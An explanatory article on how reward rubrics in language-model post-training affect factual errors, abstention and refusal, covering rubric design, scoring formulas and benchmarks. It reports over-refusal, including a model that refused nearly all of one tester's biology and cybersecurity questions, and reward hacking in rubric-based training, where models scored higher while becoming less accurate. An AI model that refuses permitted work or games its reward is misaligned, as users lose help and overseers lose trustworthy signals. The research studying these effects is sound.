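# How reward rubrics affect factuality, abstention and refusal in language models

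## What is a reward rubric, and how does it change a model?

A reward rubric is a written set of criteria that people or other AI models use to judge a language model's answers during training. The rubric may weight each criterion, and it needs a rule for combining the separate verdicts into one judgement. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. The wording and weighting of the criteria can therefore change how often the finished model states falsehoods, how often it says that it doesn't know, and which requests it declines.

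Developers use rubrics after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A pretrained model has learned many facts but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. The stages that turn such a model into an assistant are called post-training. Developers usually train the model to imitate example answers first. They then have it generate its own answers and reinforce the better ones, and they use rubrics at this stage.

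The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to one prompt, which differ because it picks each word with some randomness. A human or AI grader judges the answers by the rubric. The judgement becomes a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. This process repeats for thousands of prompts. It can only reinforce what the policy already produces at least occasionally. If a model never writes "I don't know" in its sampled answers, a criterion that rewards those words never applies.

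### Three forms of rubric

The oldest form of rubric is a set of instructions to human raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. For the final evaluation, raters received written instructions to favour helpful, truthful and harmless answers, with examples of what each word meant. When these criteria conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness came first for most tasks. But raters were to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. This order of priorities differed from the one used for the training labels, where the team put helpfulness first.

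A second form replaces the human rater with an AI grader and gives it general rules. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic model writes two answers to a prompt meant to draw out harmful content. A grading model then reads both answers, together with one principle from a list of about ten, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness, while human raters still judged helpfulness. The method was partly meant to save labour. Training on human feedback typically took tens of thousands of human labels, and changing the objective meant collecting new ones. With an AI grader, developers can edit a sentence and run the grader again. OpenAI's later rule-based rewards for safety training are another example of this form.

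The third form is a checklist written for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that avoiding one earned credit. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then graded answers from the model being trained. The trained model did worse when the team used one generic list for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", because generic items miss what a particular question requires.

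Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat general principles and per-prompt checklists as one kind of object. The principles define quality before the prompt is known, and the checklist spells out that definition for a particular prompt. Shan and Shao also find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several production models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the documentation is often partial.

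When AI graders replace human raters, people still influence the reward, but less directly. Researchers at Anthropic chose the constitutional principles in a way that Bai and colleagues themselves call "fairly ad hoc". When an AI writes a checklist, the human contribution is often a reference answer that the AI consults. Gunjal and colleagues measured the effect of this reference answer on HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training on AI-written checklists led to a score of 35.9% when the AI had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not; training on human-written checklists led to 34.8%. The one-point gap between the human-written checklists and the AI-written ones that used a reference answer is too small to read much into. The larger drop without a reference answer suggests that an AI writes good checklists mainly when somebody has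 already supplied a good answer.

### From verdicts to a number

Where graders compare answers, developers need a way to turn "this one is better" into a score. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and equal scores give a probability of one half. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs this way on every pair from each ranking, so nine ranked answers yielded 36 comparisons. The trained reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

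Where the grader instead checks criteria one by one, the standard reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets it and 0 if not. With equal weights, the formula gives the fraction of criteria met.

Suppose a rubric scores answers on completeness, clarity and accuracy. Answer A is complete and clear but contains an error. Answer B is accurate and clear but incomplete. The table gives each answer's score before division by the total weight, and the probability of preferring A if a reward model reproduced those scores exactly.

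| Weights for completeness, clarity, accuracy | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.12 |

The answers and the wording of the criteria are the same across the rows. The exact probabilities depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing by the total weight turns 4 and 2 into 0.8 and 0.4, which lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.60 but keeps the answers in the same order.

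### From a number to a changed model

Most of the recent work on rubrics updates the policy with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), each answer gets its reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

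A positive advantage raises the probability of that answer and a negative one lowers it, with a cap on how much any single update can change. In a group of only A and B, the weights 3, 1, 1 give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. The weights 1, 1, 3 swap the signs. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so scores of 4 and 2 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.8 and 0.4. In a group of two, a small difference in scores therefore has the same effect as a large one, but in larger groups the spacing between scores also matters.

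With equal weights, A and B get the same score, so both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair, even though one of the answers is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a group whose answers nearly all score the same contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of them are wrong.

Many training runs add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is subtracted from the training objective and grows as the policy's word choices drift from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues, who used an older algorithm than GRPO, included it to limit how far the policy would exploit the reward model's mistakes. A heavy penalty preserves the starting model's habits, good and bad, while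 without a penalty little besides the reward constrains the policy. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) includes the penalty in its training objective, but the main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) omit it. Two studies can therefore train on similar rubrics and get different amounts of change.

### What gets lost along the way

A grader turns the rubric's text into verdicts, the verdicts are combined into a reward, and the reward is used to train the policy. Each step loses some information. The text may omit a requirement. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital. Omissions also matter in full training runs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*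 (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that even with a strong AI grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model had improved mostly in completeness and had become less factually correct.

Verdicts are also noisy. The raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and human raters have biases of their own. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that the way developers pool several raters' judgements also affects what information reaches training. If a majority vote settles each label, a six-to-four split and a unanimous verdict both enter training as "yes", whereas recording the percentage would keep them distinct. AI graders' errors are more lopsided. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several AI graders with the majority verdict of three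 frontier models, a stronger reference that can still be wrong. GPT-4o-mini credited criteria that the panel rejected in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its scientific ones, well above the rate at which it wrongly withheld credit. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%.

A reward model adds another approximation. The one behind InstructGPT correctly predicted preferences 72.4% of the time for raters it had learned from and 69.6% of the time for unfamiliar raters. A weighted sum avoids that problem, but Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that quite different patterns of met and unmet criteria can add up to the same reward, as A and B do under equal weights.

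Worse, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. If the right decision about an emergency and a reminder to drink water carry the same weight, a model can earn the same credit much more easily with the reminder. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test of a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical checklists. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria, the kind it had trained on, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer suited the patient. An AI model graded both. The researchers then sorted the training criteria into groups without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. The rule for combining the criteria is therefore as much a part of the rubric as the criteria themselves.

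Grouping has a drawback. In the example with A and B, if completeness and accuracy are in one group, neither answer gets any credit for that group. Because the two also tie on clarity, the policy learns nothing until it happens to write an answer that is both complete and accurate.

The last loss comes in the update. GRPO as described here gives each answer a single advantage and applies it to the whole text, so when A wins, training reinforces its false sentence along with its true ones. Shan and Shao similarly observe that a reward for a whole response can hide which part earned or lost the credit. This seems to me the most awkward step for factual accuracy, because a long answer with one error needs its true and false sentences treated differently.

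### Errors, abstentions and refusals

Research on rubrics deals with three behaviours: factual errors, abstentions and refusals. In everyday speech, "refusing to answer" can mean either of the last two. A factual error is a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In an abstention, a model declines to answer because it lacks the information or because the evidence does not settle the question, as when a user asks who won an election held after its training data ends. In a refusal, a model declines because a content policy restricts the request, as when a user asks for a private person's home address, whether or not the model could supply it.

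von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, draw this line through a taxonomy of 16 categories. On the "should not" side they put privacy, legal compliance and sexual or violent content, among others. The "cannot" side includes missing information, which is abstention in the sense above, but also missing skills, questions with a false or incoherent premise, and tasks outside the model's channels, such as drawing a picture with a text-only system. The categories overlap. A text-only model asked for an explicit image has both kinds of reason to decline, so the taxonomy allows several labels for one response.

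The difference between refusal and abstention matters when writing criteria because they are correct under different conditions. The request and the policy determine whether a model should refuse, so a more knowledgeable model should refuse the same things. Whether it should abstain depends on what that particular model knows, which a rubric writer cannot tell from the prompt. A criterion that only credits "declines politely" rewards both behaviours without distinguishing them.

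Under the three-criterion rubric, the score for the reply "I don't know" depends on the wording of the accuracy criterion. The reply is clear but incomplete. It fails a presence criterion, which requires an answer to include something ("states the correct date"), so it scores 1 under the weights 1, 1, 3. It passes an absence criterion, which requires an answer to leave something out ("contains no false statement"), so it scores 4, the same as answer B. With the absence criterion, the two replies tie for any choice of weights, and a needless "I can't help with that" would also get the same score.

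## How are factuality, abstention and refusal measured?

A model trained on a new rubric may give fewer false answers, give fewer true answers and say "I don't know" more often. Whether that counts as progress depends on the metric. Evaluators use different metrics for short factual questions, long answers and restricted requests, and a developer can improve a model's score on almost any one of them by making the model worse in some other way.

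### Scoring short answers

The simplest tests of factuality ask questions that have a single short answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A grading model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. With $c$, $i$ and $n$ as the counts of these grades, the usual metrics are

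$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+i+n} \qquad \text{accuracy on attempted questions} = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

$$\text{harmonic mean of the two} = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n} \qquad \text{penalised score} = \frac{c-p\,i}{c+i+n}$$

The harmonic mean, often called the F-score or F1, is an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers. The penalised score gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-p$ for a wrong answer, where the evaluator chooses $p$. The table applies these metrics to three models given the same 100 questions.

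| Metric | Model X: 50 right, 50 wrong | Model Y: 45 right, 15 wrong, 40 abstentions | Model Z: 4 right, 1 wrong, 95 abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| Accuracy | **50%** | 45% | 4% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 50% | 75% | **80%** |
| Harmonic mean | 50% | **56%** | 8% |
| Penalised score, p = 1 | 0.00 | **0.30** | 0.03 |
| Penalised score, p = 9 | −4.00 | −0.90 | **−0.05** |

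Each model comes first on at least one metric. On the penalised score, the ranking depends on $p$, the points deducted per error. X leads when $p$ is below about 0.14, Y leads between about 0.14 and 2.9, and Z leads above that. At $p = 9$, a model that never answered would score 0 and beat all three. No choice of penalty is neutral, since reporting accuracy alone is the same as setting $p = 0$.

The harmonic mean rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a model always gains by guessing when its chance of being right is above one half, but their formula implies a lower threshold for weak models. Replacing an abstention with a guess that has probability $q$ of being right adds $2q$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so the score rises whenever $q$ is more than half the current score. A model with a harmonic mean of 40% therefore gains from any guess with more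 than a 20% chance of being right.

Real models differ in the same way as X, Y and Z. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong reference answers, and tested the leading models of the time. GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and got 53.8% of those right. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and got 54.1% of those right. Across all the questions, GPT-5 answered 50.9% correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% correctly. Accuracy on attempted questions is a poor guide to which model knew more, because each model chose which questions to attempt.

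Scores also depend on the grader's instructions. Suppose a model offers three guesses at the names of Barack Obama's children, one of them right, and doesn't choose between them. The original SimpleQA instructions class this reply as incorrect, while those for SimpleQA Verified class it as not attempted. A model that had merely learned to list candidates would therefore have a lower error rate under the newer instructions. Both versions accept "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure", because it settles on the right answer.

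### Error curves and calibration

X, Y and Z could all be the same model. Suppose X gives a confidence with each answer, and an evaluator discards the 40 least confident answers. If 35 of those were wrong and 5 were right, the remaining answers match Y's record. Discarding the next 55, of which 41 were right, leaves Z's record. A curve of the error rate on attempted questions against the answer rate would pass through all three, with 50% errors when the model answers everything, 25% when it answers 60% of questions, and 20% when it answers 5%.

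Such a curve helps show what a rubric has changed. If training only raised the answering threshold, the model has moved along its old curve. If the model can now answer more questions correctly, or is better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones, the curve is lower. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. That looks like movement along a curve, but one point per model isn't enough to confirm this.

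Drawing the curve requires a confidence score for every answer. An evaluator can ask the model for a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. Wei and colleagues tried both methods, repeating each question 100 times for the second. The 2024 models they tested consistently gave percentages higher than their actual accuracy. Repetition worked better for OpenAI's o1-preview, where the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched its accuracy.

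Two measures summarise calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence $p_j$ and the outcome $y_j$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting by the number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (p_j - y_j)^2 \qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

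Lower is better for both expected calibration error and Brier score, but the two can rank models differently. A model that gets half its answers right and always states 50% confidence has a perfect expected calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. A model that states 90% confidence for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one has a worse expected calibration error, 0.10, but a better Brier score, 0.01. Only the second model's confidence helps users decide which answers to trust, so expected calibration error should not be the only measure used.

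### Current scores on short answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. They tell the model beforehand to answer only if it is confident. Their main score is the penalised score with $p = 1$, multiplied by 100. They also report a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly. This rate would be 100% for X, 27% for Y and 1% for Z. In late 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8 on the main score and only three scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth with a score of zero.

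Scores have risen a lot since then. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, drops questions that most models had mastered. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on it, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but neither has the highest net score.

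A weak model can have a low hallucination rate. In the earlier standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can know few of the answers, so its record probably resembles Z's.

These tests measure a model's recall of facts from training. Haas and colleagues found that scores on SimpleQA Verified became nearly perfect once models could use tools such as search. Developers also run private tests, which are harder to interpret. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

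### Questions that nobody could answer

All the questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have known answers, but other tests include questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training.

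Each question has a label for whether the model should abstain, so evaluators can also measure abstention recall and precision. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Evaluators often combine the two in a harmonic mean. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain, reports accuracy on answerable questions separately.

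Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so their scores are out of date. They found that larger models abstained no better than smaller ones, and that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar effect in newer models. It gave models pictures and instructions for a robot, including some instructions that were impossible to follow, and found that more reasoning effort lowered abstention across OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family.

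Two tests from autumn 2026 suggest that some current models abstain often but not very selectively. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for two models.

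The Arctic results also show a weakness in the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions with a right answer and about 74% of those without one. If the two sets are equal in size, it scores about 63%, which is lower than the 67% a model would score by abstaining on every question.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about land change from satellite images. On questions with insufficient evidence, GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, so their abstention recall was nearly identical. But on questions answerable from the images, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs, mostly without opening an image, while Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 4.2%. Across all runs, roughly 30% of GPT-6 Astra's abstentions were appropriate, compared with roughly 80% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Tests of models trained to abstain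 therefore need answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones.

### Scoring long answers

A biography or medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single grade of correct or incorrect is not enough. Evaluators instead have a language model split the answer into claims and check each one against evidence. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) checks claims in biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, discards irrelevant claims and looks for evidence with Google Search. VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) also uses search but extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice.

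All three measure factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. If $S$ claims are supported and $U$ are not, precision is $S/(S+U)$. Precision alone favours replies that make few claims, because a model can reach 100% with a single supported claim. FActScore also leaves out replies in which the model declines to answer, so it has the same weakness as accuracy on attempted questions.

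SAFE's developers therefore added recall at $K$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want, and combined it with precision:

$$P = \frac{S}{S+U} \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. For other answers, the evaluator's choice of $K$ can change which one scores higher. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and a long one makes 50, of which 40 are supported. At $K = 40$, the short answer has a recall of 25% and an F1 of 0.40, while the long one has a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.89. At $K = 10$, the short answer's F1 rises to 1.00 and the long one's stays at 0.89.

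Recall at $K$ also differs from rubric coverage, the share of the requested content that an answer contains. Any supported claim counts towards $K$, so a model can reach $K$ with easy facts and still omit the one the user needed. All of these scores depend on the judge, the evidence source and the filter for irrelevant claims, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable.

### Scoring refusals

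Safety tests need both requests that the policy restricts and requests that it permits, because a model that refuses everything would never break the policy but would also refuse every permitted request. Evaluators measure the share of answers to restricted requests that break the policy and the share of permitted requests that the model refuses, which is the over-refusal rate.

The permitted prompts have to resemble unsafe ones, because few models refuse an ordinary question. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) is a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) applies the same idea on a much larger scale. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests written in the elaborate style of attempts to get around a model's safety training.

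Randomness in the model's output affects these counts. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 2,650 prompts from XSTest and two other sets. Each model first picked its most probable word at every step, then repeated the test at a high temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely. On average, 91.9% of the original refusals remained refusals. But when the researchers drew ten answers per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts a model had originally refused produced at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Evaluators who compare two rubrics should therefore use the same sampling settings and number of attempts for both models.

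Counting refusals also leaves out how the model refuses. Evaluators can score refusal style separately by checking whether the reply explains the limit, lectures the user or suggests a safe alternative. They can also rate how helpful each answer is and average the ratings over safe answers only, so that detailed help with something dangerous doesn't raise the score.

That average can mislead when the set of safe answers changes. For example, a model might give 60 safe answers with an average helpfulness of 3 out of 4, and 40 unsafe ones. If retraining turns the 40 unsafe answers into curt refusals, each rated 1, average helpfulness over safe answers falls from 3.0 to 2.2, even though none of the original 60 answers got worse. The average can only be interpreted alongside the rate of policy-violating answers.

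OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate is "among the lowest" of any recent model. Both companies base these claims on their own tests and their own definitions of a permitted request.

### Why abstention and refusal need separate scores

A test that labels every non-answer "not attempted" can't distinguish a lack of knowledge from a refusal. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from one independent tester, Vals AI. Anthropic, the model's developer, allowed an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer in its place. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, so neither set measured Claude Fable 5's knowledge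 of biology.

Evidence also suggests that abstention and refusal are connected inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt calls for abstention because it concerns something fictional or unverifiable, and another calls for refusal because it concerns something real but sensitive. Each of these has a harmless counterpart that the model should answer. The researchers ran the prompts through three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and through versions of the same models with extra training in both behaviours.

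Abstention and refusal were each represented by a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each layer). This direction, which points from answering towards declining, is the average difference between the activations for the behaviour and those for its harmless counterpart. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A simple classifier trained to detect refusal also recognised abstention with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on abstention recognised refusal with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance.

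Differences between the behaviours were pronounced mainly in the last layers, where the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and the refusal-specific direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either direction to a model's activations generally made it decline more harmless prompts, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. Their results fit that account, but they kept only sets of prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, and a question about a fictional person is an easier case than one about a real fact that the model has not learned.

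Their training results are more relevant to rubrics. Before settling on a method, they trained each model to imitate examples of only one of the two behaviours, and measured both. GPT-5 judged the answers. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Safe XSTest prompts declined, before and after abstention training | TriviaQA questions declined, before and after safety training | TriviaQA questions answered correctly, before and after safety training |
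|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.4% → 59.6% | 17.2% → 32.3% | 63.1% → 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% → 54.8% | 24.5% → 40.0% | 45.3% → 39.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.8% → 68.6% | 12.2% → 41.9% | 68.2% → 45.5% |

Training two of the three models to say "I don't know" made them decline many more safe prompts. Safety training made all three decline more trivia questions and get fewer right, yet Llama's share of wrong answers barely fell, from 19.8% to 19.2%. Training on abstention first and safety second avoided much of this damage, while the reverse order left Llama declining 74.8% of safe prompts. The models are small and were trained without a reward, so the effects may differ in size with rubric-based rewards, but they are still a good reason to measure both abstention and refusal after changing the criteria for either one.

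### Choosing metrics for a rubric change

A fair test of a rubric change includes at least one metric that should improve and one that would reveal the likely damage.

| Change to the rubric | Metrics that would reveal the benefit | Metrics that would reveal the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger penalty for wrong short answers | Share of all questions answered wrongly; penalised score | Accuracy; answer rate |
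| Credit for "I don't know" | Abstention recall; error at a fixed answer rate | Abstention precision; over-refusal rate |
| Credit for well-judged confidence | Brier score; expected calibration error | Accuracy |
| Penalty for unsupported claims in long answers | Factual precision | Recall at K; rubric coverage |
| More weight on completeness | Rubric coverage; recall at K | Factual precision; number of unsupported claims |
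| Stricter criteria for unsafe requests | Rate of policy-violating answers | Over-refusal rate; answer rate on factual questions |
| Penalty for needless refusals | Over-refusal rate | Rate of policy-violating answers |
| Credit for useful content in a refusal | Helpfulness over safe answers; refusal style | Rate of policy-violating answers |

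## What do human raters reward when told to pick the better answer?

The shortest possible rubric is an instruction to pick the better answer, with no criteria given. Developers have collected a good deal of preference data with instructions not much longer than that. Coyne quotes an Anthropic team that let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Raters still apply criteria, but nobody has written them down, so researchers have to infer them from the raters' choices.

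### Which errors lower an overall score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to infer these unwritten criteria. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten types of error each text contained, including factual errors, distortions of information supplied in the request, and refusals of reasonable requests. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

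Declining a reasonable request, which includes both over-refusal and needless abstention, lowered raters' scores most. Factual errors and distortions lowered them much less. Training on scores like these would therefore tend to reward a wrong guess more than an honest "I don't know". Four other types of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, probably because each occurred in under 1% of the texts.

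Raters may not notice factual errors, or they may notice them and not mind much, and the regression can't distinguish the two. Some evidence suggests that they don't notice. Crowdworkers' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether a text declined the request but only 0.64 on factual errors. Noisy labels also push a regression weight towards zero. The training signal is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. Stricter instructions help if raters see errors and disregard them, while raters who can't see the errors need time, sources or expertise.

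Raters also let their judgement of one quality affect their judgement of others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked these irrelevant texts as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions, even though the mismatch did not make them any less true.

### How tone affects judgements of fact

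In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if expert in it. Crowdworkers then marked the errors. Because changing the tone might also change the number of real errors, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

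The researchers knew what they were testing when they labeled the texts, so their labels are not a perfect reference. They also left out texts that declined the request. This could have affected the results, because the cautious instruction raised the share of such texts from 3.5% to 24%, but the conclusions hold with those texts included. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. That alone is weak evidence that raters reward assertiveness, because good answers may simply seem more assertive.

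### Hedges in preference data and reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in existing preference data. They searched four datasets for hedges, such as "I think it's", and for confident phrases, such as "I'm certain it's". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and confident phrases in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct pairings, hedged answers won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. The raters preferred plain statements to both hedged and confident ones, and liked hedges least. One of the four datasets is synthetic, as its title indicates, so the counts do not describe human raters alone.

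A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much larger gap than any in the labels themselves. Zhou and colleagues used it to score different openings of an answer to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater picks the plain one. However, the openings contained no answer, so they were unlike the texts the model was trained on, and the exact scores deserve little weight.

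In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models' scores. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and compared two copies of the same answer, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair.

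This seems to conflict with the finding that plain statements beat confident ones, but the two tests offered different choices. Zhou and colleagues included a plain option, whereas Leng and colleagues compared high confidence only with low confidence, which works like a hedge.

Newer reward models show the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: the one Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking. They defined a good reward model as one that ranks a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five models tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong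 one fell by 22.6% on average.

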